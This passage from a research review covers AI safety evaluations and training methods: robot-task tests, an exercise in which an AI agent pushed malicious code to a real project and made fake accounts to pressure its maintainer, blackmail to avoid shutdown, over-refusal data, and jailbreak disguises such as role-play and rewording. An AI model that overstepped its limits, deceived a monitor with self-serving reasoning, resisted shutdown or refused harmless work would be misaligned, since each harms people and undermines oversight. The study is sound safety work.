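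Most of Claude's failures came from giving in to pushback. In the control loops, Claude caused a hazardous result by following the original instruction in only two of 220 episodes, but it gave in to pushback in 54 more. It had flagged the hazard in all but one of its unsafe episodes. The GPT models never gave in during 1,131 episodes with pushback.

Alt points out that the reassurances gave no evidence that the operator had understood the hazard. A few of the replies are relevant to the risk. In the candle task, for example, the operator says they light that candle in the same place every week, which a person might reasonably take into account. But a reagent fridge is unsuitable for *Salmonella* however briefly the sample needs to stay cold. In most of these cases, the model seems to have given the operator's wishes more weight than a danger it had already identified.

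Ten tasks had a second version that included a safe way to do the job, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. This cut unsafe actions from 18% to 8% in single answers and from 40% to 25% in the control loops. Some models had evidently acted dangerously mainly to finish the task. But the models took the safe option in only 29% of control-loop episodes, compared with 55% of single answers.

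The benign controls used the same scenes and instructions but removed the hazard, for example by replacing the knife with a wooden spoon. In the control loops, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of these tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra 28%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. More than a third of the unfinished tasks followed a failed robot movement, so they weren't all due to caution. But the GPT models left tasks unfinished mostly in the laboratory, where they often stopped to ask how to dispose of harmless liquids. They may have treated liquid waste in a laboratory as a warning sign, much as other models treat alarming words. They still declined at least 90% of the hazardous tasks and finished most of the harmless ones, so a general reluctance to act can't explain their low rates.

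Eleven tasks are too few to show which change of setting matters most. Only the switch from a written description to a picture had a statistically clear effect by itself, and Alt didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Repeating each task ten times gives a more precise result for that scene but no evidence about other scenes. All eleven tasks also had one clearly right answer, so they don't test how models handle minor or uncertain risks. The contrast between 2% and 80% in the same model is large enough to trust despite these limits, but differences of ten points between models may not be.

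### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

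The conditions made this more likely. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because it hadn't been clear that they would need that instruction.

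In a hacking exercise, words such as "attack" and "exploit" describe the assigned job, so they can't serve as warnings. The hazard depends on whether the target belongs to the exercise, and a model has to work that out from the evidence. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model sincerely believed that, it missed the hazard because nobody had pointed it out.

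### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, simulating the responses to its actions so that nothing it did reached the outside world. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked it about the situation.

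After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

The summary stated the fact that made the action harmful, and the model could draw the right conclusion from it when asked, so a missing label can't explain the attack. One published excerpt shows Mythos 5 trying to reconcile contradictory statements in the summary, so it may not have fully accepted the additions while it was working. But a model that cared whether they were true would have had good reason to stop and check.

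An explicit order worked much better than the facts alone. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. This resembles a response to labels, but it may equally be ordinary obedience, because developers train models to follow instructions. Three failures in 25 is still a high rate for such a direct order, although developers normally put such orders in their own instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

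The direct questions also acted as a kind of label, because they raised the issue of harm and nothing during the task did. In the replays, models mentioned harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the model may never have considered harm. The replays therefore rule out ignorance of the facts as the main cause, but they don't show how often the model recognised the harm when it acted.

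When models did consider whether the maintainer was real, they often found reasons to conclude that the maintainer was not. Mythos 5, for example, inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't show that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. They call this "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing a task influences what a model concludes about the evidence.

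All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so a careless but unbiased model would also make most of its mistakes in that direction. Better evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, without any new evidence to support this. Such reasoning also makes oversight harder, because a monitor that reads it may accept the claim that the target is simulated. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason.

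### Other models and awareness of being tested

Six of the seven models in the replays, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

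AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. For most of the newer models, the reasoning was mainly about harm or the limits of the task, which gives more reason to expect restraint when an attack is easy.

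GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate in the hacking exercises is surprising because in SayDo it rarely took a hazardous action and never gave in to pushback. A model that is careful in one kind of agent task evidently won't always be careful in another. However, in 89% of its runs in the hacking exercises, Astra's reasoning correctly identified the tool results as fabricated. The 32% may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real target, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

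The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it is suspicion, the newer models may have been responding to signs of a safety test, which are another kind of surface cue, and could behave worse where those signs are absent.

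## Training aimed at the harm instead of the wording

If a model refuses requests because of their wording, its developers could train it on something closer to the harm. This training can look more effective than it is, because a model can do better on disguised requests by refusing more of everything or by learning to recognise the disguises used in training. The training works only if it reduces harmful behaviour under disguises and in settings that the training data left out, without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

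Retraining with varied grammar and fine-tuning on the harmless parts of harmful requests both changed the training examples, but each example still paired a request with a refusal or an answer. Other methods use a different training signal.

### Treating plain and disguised requests alike

Models often refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly but answer it when someone adds a role-play or hides it in a long list of harmless requests. To correct this, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind recorded a model's refusal of the plain request, then fine-tuned the model to give the same response to the disguised version (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). Nobody has to write new refusals, and a developer who changes the policy can regenerate the data.

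They also tried a version that works on activations. It minimises the average of

‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

Neither version includes any judgement of harm. The model learns to do whatever it already did with the plain request, so if it refuses that request because of an alarming word, it may learn only to find that word in the disguised version. If it already answers a harmful request that is calmly worded, it has no refusal to copy. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. To prevent this, they kept only the 830 to 1,330 examples in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one.

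The table shows their results for two models. The first two columns of figures count each disguised harmful request separately, and the last two give the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The WildJailbreak requests are harmless but written like jailbreaks.

| Model and training | ClearHarm, harmful answers | WildguardTest, harmful answers | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
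|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained on its own refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained on activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Trained on an older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Trained on its own refusals | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Trained on activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
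| Trained on an older model's refusals | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |

Harmful answers became much rarer, but Gemini also refused many more harmless requests. The share of harmless requests it answered fell about twice as much on WildJailbreak as on XSTest, which is what we'd expect if Gemini had partly learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Every training example paired a disguised request with a refusal, so that rule fitted the data perfectly. Wei and colleagues had noticed a similar fault in Claude v1.3, which refused role play whether or not it was harmful.

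Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples to fix the loss of helpfulness, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation. Some other training settings reduced helpfulness less, but also improved safety less. The tests used both familiar and new disguises, but the published rates combine them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement carried over to the new ones.

Training Gemini on an older model's refusals instead of its own gave most of the same safety with less over-refusal. For Gemini, pairing the disguised requests with refusals seems to have mattered more than using its own refusals. Gemma refused more harmless requests when trained on the older model's refusals, so the effect may depend on the model.

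The researchers also used consistency training against sycophancy, teaching models to give the same answer whether or not the user suggested a wrong one. After training, Gemma 3 27B resisted the wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and lost no accuracy on ordinary questions. Consistency suits this problem better because a user's opinion never changes the right answer to a factual question, while the context of a request sometimes changes the right response. If a user mentions losing their job and then asks about tall bridges, a model that had learned to ignore everything around the question would also ignore the job loss.

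### Making a model forget harmful answers

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a very simple surface cue in safety data for models that read both images and text: the first word of the question. In VLGuard, a popular training set, one common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions. "Share" opened only harmful ones, and more than half of those had a refusal as the target answer, although neither word has anything to do with harm.

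A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model fine-tuned on this data learned the correlation. It refused 4.5% of harmless questions as originally written and 91.8% when they began with "Share". Rewording harmful questions to begin with the common question word made the model less likely to refuse them, as the table shows. An attack counted as successful if any of three rewordings got a harmful answer.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, reworded | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, with "Share" |
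|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning, by pushing predictions away | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning, by scrambling activations | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Some of the rise in harmful answers comes from having three attempts, since the rate for the model without safety training also rose, from 64.3% to 90.3%. With one attempt, the fine-tuned model's rate still rose from 0.2% to 24.7%. Paraphrases without the question word had little effect.

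Chen and colleagues replaced refusal training with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model. Their more successful method minimises ‖M(x) − c·v‖², where M(x) is the model's activations in one part of the network for a harmful example x, v is a random vector and c is a constant. This scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. A second term trains the model on harmless examples to preserve its other abilities. The training signal therefore acts on the model's representations, and no target answer contains a refusal.

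The improvement carried over to SPA-VL, a dataset the researchers didn't use for this training. With three rewordings, harmful answers there fell from 52.1% before safety training to 22.6% after unlearning, compared with 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised refusals of SPA-VL's harmless questions from 14.7% to 68.7%, while unlearning raised them only to 18.1%. Accuracy on general questions about images fell by one or two points.

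However, the unlearned model refused only 4.7% of harmful questions and gave off-topic answers to 94.0%. These answers prevent harm, but they give the user no explanation, and the user may not realise that anything has gone wrong. They also weaken the evidence on over-refusal. The measure counts only refusals, so an off-topic answer to a harmless question that resembles a harmful one would count as an answer. The small loss on general image questions suggests that the model rarely gives off-topic answers in everyday use, but those questions don't resemble harmful ones.

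Chen and colleagues describe unlearning as label-free because it needs no refusals. But it still requires dividing the data into examples to forget and examples to keep, and the opening words still differ between the two groups. Rewording still has an effect (from 1.3% to 10.2% and from 1.3% to 7.6%), which suggests that a weaker form of the shortcut survived. Rewriting the questions so that both groups begin with the same words would be a simpler remedy, but the main comparison does not include this condition.

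### Reasoning about rules

In 2024, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to try to improve how its o1 and o3 models decide whether to refuse a request. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a reasoning model first receives a request together with the relevant written policy and an instruction to consult it. The developers record its reasoning and answer, discard unsafe examples, and then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correctly refusing or complying.

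This gives the model a chance to notice what a calm request would lead to, but it still has to think of the policy. In the published excerpts of o3's reasoning about the two pyrotechnics questions, the model discussed weapons and the rules on them when it got the alarming version, but described the calm version as a technical calculation and went ahead with it. In this pair, the wording seems to have determined whether the model applied the policy.

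### Reasoning about consequences

Wu and colleagues tried to make models consider the result of an answer instead of the wording of the request. Their training set, CS-Chain-4k, has 4,000 requests, many of which sound safer or more dangerous than they are. For each request, a larger model reasoned about what an answer would lead to, then wrote one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B on these examples and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on two other datasets built from the same requests. One had general reasoning about safety, and the other had that dataset's answers without the reasoning.

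The table shows the results for Qwen. The first two columns give the average share of harmful requests the model answered under two attacks, persuasive rewording and an automatically generated suffix.

| Training | Persuasive rewording | Added suffix | XSTest, answered | CB-Bench, harmful compliance | CB-Bench, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 76.0% | 65.6% | 60.6% | 26.0% |
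| Answers only | 37.3% | 43.3% | 68.7% | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| General safety reasoning | 42.2% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Consequence reasoning | 35.3% | 37.3% | 70.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |

Training on reasoning about consequences halved the success of persuasive rewording, and so did training on answers alone. The two results differed by two points, well within their margins of error of about four points each. Against a third attack, the model trained only on answers did best. Most of the protection therefore came from the choice of requests and answers, and the reasoning added little.

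Reasoning did help limit over-refusal. The clearest comparison is between general safety reasoning and the same answers with the reasoning removed, because nothing else changed. Including the reasoning lowered over-refusal on CB-Bench from 68.8% to 55.0%. In Mistral, it also raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 41.9% to 62.4%, and consequence reasoning raised it to 67.9%. But Mistral answered 70.7% before any of this training, so reasoning reduced the over-refusal caused by training without eliminating it.

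The case for reasoning about consequences in particular is weaker. In both models, over-refusal on CB-Bench was less than two points lower with consequence reasoning than with general reasoning. According to the paper, a much larger model wrote the consequence reasoning, which could explain a gap that small.

Wu and colleagues report that their data reduces over-refusal. It did for Qwen on XSTest, but on CB-Bench over-refusal doubled, from 26.0% to 53.2%. A model that had learned to judge outcomes should have become less sensitive to the sinister backgrounds in that benchmark. The trained model may just have become more cautious, but either way the training failed on the kind of request it was meant to help with.

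In an earlier experiment in the same paper, prompting the original Qwen to consider consequences cut the share of persuasively reworded requests it answered from 72.8% to 27.0%, a lower rate than any fine-tuned version reached. The same prompt cut the share of XSTest questions it answered from 65.6% to 50.0%. The model evidently had some ability to recognise these harms that it didn't use by default, although a prompt about consequences also encourages caution in general.

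Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained probes on requests whose wording and outcome agreed, then tested them on requests where the two conflicted. The probes identified harmful outcomes almost perfectly in Qwen's middle layers, but less accurately in later ones. Probes that relied on alarming backgrounds would have got the conflicting requests wrong. These probes may still have used another cue, since the harmless questions are usually about the law and the harmful ones usually aren't.

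In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) require a model to write about the safety of a request before answering, but the reward does not depend on what it writes, so the model develops its own reasoning. It gains points for refusing requests labelled harmful and loses them for refusing requests labelled harmless, with a bonus for useful answers to harmless requests. The paper reports better resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks and less over-refusal after fewer than 200 training steps. The reward relies on labelled requests, and Wu and colleagues blame such labels for superficial refusals. If labels can teach good judgement when the model reasons first and the reward discourages both kinds of mistake, superficial refusals may come less from the labels than from training data that lets a model earn the reward by responding to wording alone.

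### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, keeps the reasoning over written policies but changes the reward. Under deliberative alignment, the model decided whether to comply or refuse. Now it can also give a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail. One reward model scores the safety of the final answer, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

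r = h · s.

Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal well and offering safer alternatives. Suppose someone asks a technical question that could have an innocent or a dangerous purpose, and the model tries three responses. With made-up scores, the rewards might be:

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
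| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model doesn't need to work out the user's intent, because the general answer is best in either case. This helps when a calmly worded request leaves the hazard unstated, because the hazard would still be visible in detailed instructions. The policy's test changed accordingly, from whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier.

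Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with the new method and one to refuse, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe answers otherwise. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially when the prompt was malicious, by more than one point on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mostly to less serious failures.

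People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 improved even more on o3, but those models differ in many other ways. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages describe how serious the unsafe answers were, not how many there were.

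The controlled comparison is good evidence that scoring answers improves the balance between safety and helpfulness. It's weaker evidence that this training handles disguised requests, because the prompts came from ordinary traffic and the main results don't compare calm and alarming versions of the same harmful request. GPT-5 withheld technical details that o3 had supplied in response to the calm pyrotechnics question, but that is only one example. In Said and Sani's later tests, GPT-5.1 still gave unsafe answers much more often when a request was in the past tense, so the new training, if GPT-5.1 kept it, didn't remove the weakness.

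Alarming wording in the user's prompt could still affect the reward, because both reward models see the prompt as well as the answer. A model that judges answers can also learn shortcuts. Feng and colleagues' guard models judged harmful answers more leniently when the answers began with a stock refusal.

Some harms don't appear in the answer, since a list of bridges is the same text whether or not the person asking is in crisis. Abdulhai and colleagues went a step further for deception by rewarding a model according to what its listener ended up believing, which is an effect on a person. Doing the same for distress would require a realistic simulation of someone in crisis.

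### Teaching a model why

When a model works as an agent, the hazard may be its own plan rather than a user's harmful request. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this without just teaching the model to recognise the scenario. They tested whether models would resort to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

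They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, but this worked poorly. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an added instruction, such as telling the model to think carefully about its role and oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it more often explained its ethical reasons. In a third dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the model itself faced no temptation.

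| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because the model resisted the temptation in every example in both sets. The added instructions may also have improved its conduct in other ways, such as by making it more open with the people it worked for. The quality of the advice data mattered a lot too. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution before training, and without that step misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

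The advice data is more impressive than its score alone suggests, because training on advice about someone else's choice improved the model's behaviour when it made its own choices with tools. The data also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misconduct on such audits. Training this way is risky because developers could see a near-perfect score and conclude that they had fixed the wider problem.

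Kutasov and colleagues found signs that the effects of the original safety training depended on the setting. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harm had used chat without tools. When they added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to this training, behaviour in the three tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the task. The improvement was small, and they made both changes together, so it is unclear which one helped. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on the name, even though the name doesn't affect how harmful an action is.

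The main results don't include a measure of over-refusal. A model trained on thousands of examples of ethical caution might stop too often during legitimate work, as some models did in the SayDo robot tasks. The temptations in the tests are also conspicuous. In the blackmail scenario, the model finds compromising information about the person who plans to shut it down, and published excerpts show it calling its own plan blackmail before carrying it out. The dilemmas in the advice data are conspicuous too, because a user who asks for help with one has already pointed it out. Training on this data may teach a model what to do about a moral problem without teaching it to notice one.

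### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that a model without relevant safety training falls back on expectations about AIs that it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction, and that stories about well-behaved AIs change those expectations.

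OpenAI got a much less encouraging result from a similar idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which used a model the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and later training. One version of the model was midtrained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly, and a third skipped the stage. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

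On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On seven conversational tests less like the documents, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs usually differed little. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. On agentic tasks, average scores didn't differ significantly between the three versions.

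With either set of documents, the model did at least as well as the third version in every conversational test. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI safety made the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in the documents behaved. If so, the model learned more from the documents' topic than from the behaviour they described, much as a model can learn to refuse a request because of its subject instead of the harm it could cause.

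The documents also gave the AIs' reasons for their choices, so reasons alone don't guarantee that training will carry over. Anthropic's documents described a particular character in detail, while OpenAI's were short fictional cases written by other researchers. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic then added examples of ordinary chat and, in some experiments, reinforcement learning against harm. OpenAI lists documents about a model's own specification among the alternatives worth testing.

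### What each method has and hasn't been tested on

The methods target different failures, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | What the model learns from | Main evidence | Over-refusal | Important untested case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Its own response to the plain request | Harmful answers to disguised requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rose sharply in Gemini, less in Gemma 3 27B | Harmful requests that it answers even when plain |
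| Unlearning | Scrambled representations of harmful examples | 10.2% harmful answers after rewording, against 55.0% with ordinary fine-tuning | Few refusals | Off-topic answers to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones |
| Consequence reasoning | Reasoning about results, followed by an answer | Persuasive rewording fell from 72.8% to 35.3%, but to 37.3% without reasoning | Lower on XSTest for Qwen, doubled on CB-Bench | Large commercial models |
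| Safe completions | Safety and helpfulness of its final answer | A third fewer clearly unsafe answers in a controlled comparison | More helpful on harmless prompts | Answers that are harmful only for a particular user |
| Advice with reasons | Explained judgements about a user's dilemma | Misconduct fell from 22% to about 1% | No figure in the main results | Tasks in which nothing points to a dilemma |
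| Documents about AIs | Stories and descriptions of AI conduct | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% at Anthropic, with no consistent effect at OpenAI | No figure in the main results | OpenAI's documents followed by safety training |

### How well the lessons carry over

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a post about research plans, so it doesn't overturn the improvements measured in *Teaching Claude Why*. But the post came from the same company seven months later, in December 2026, and Lindsey cites several incidents as reasons for the team's change of direction.

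Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July, during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May that Anthropic had used their techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. If Mythos 5 had the same training, then training that led to very low misconduct in fictional dilemmas didn't prevent serious misconduct in a technical task that nobody had presented as a dilemma. Newer Claude models attacked less in replays of the incident, though possibly because they suspected a test.

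Lindsey's post also raises a problem for methods that depend on written reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. A developer who teaches such a model to write careful reasoning about harm can be less sure that the reasoning determines its actions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more optimistic evidence. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour, trying to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks while preserving its general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in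 audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

These results show that improvements can carry over to new tests of a failure that researchers already know how to measure. The agents relied on benchmarks to judge whether a method worked. The paper's example for jailbreaks is HarmBench, one of the two test sets in which Golchin and Wetter found so much alarming wording.
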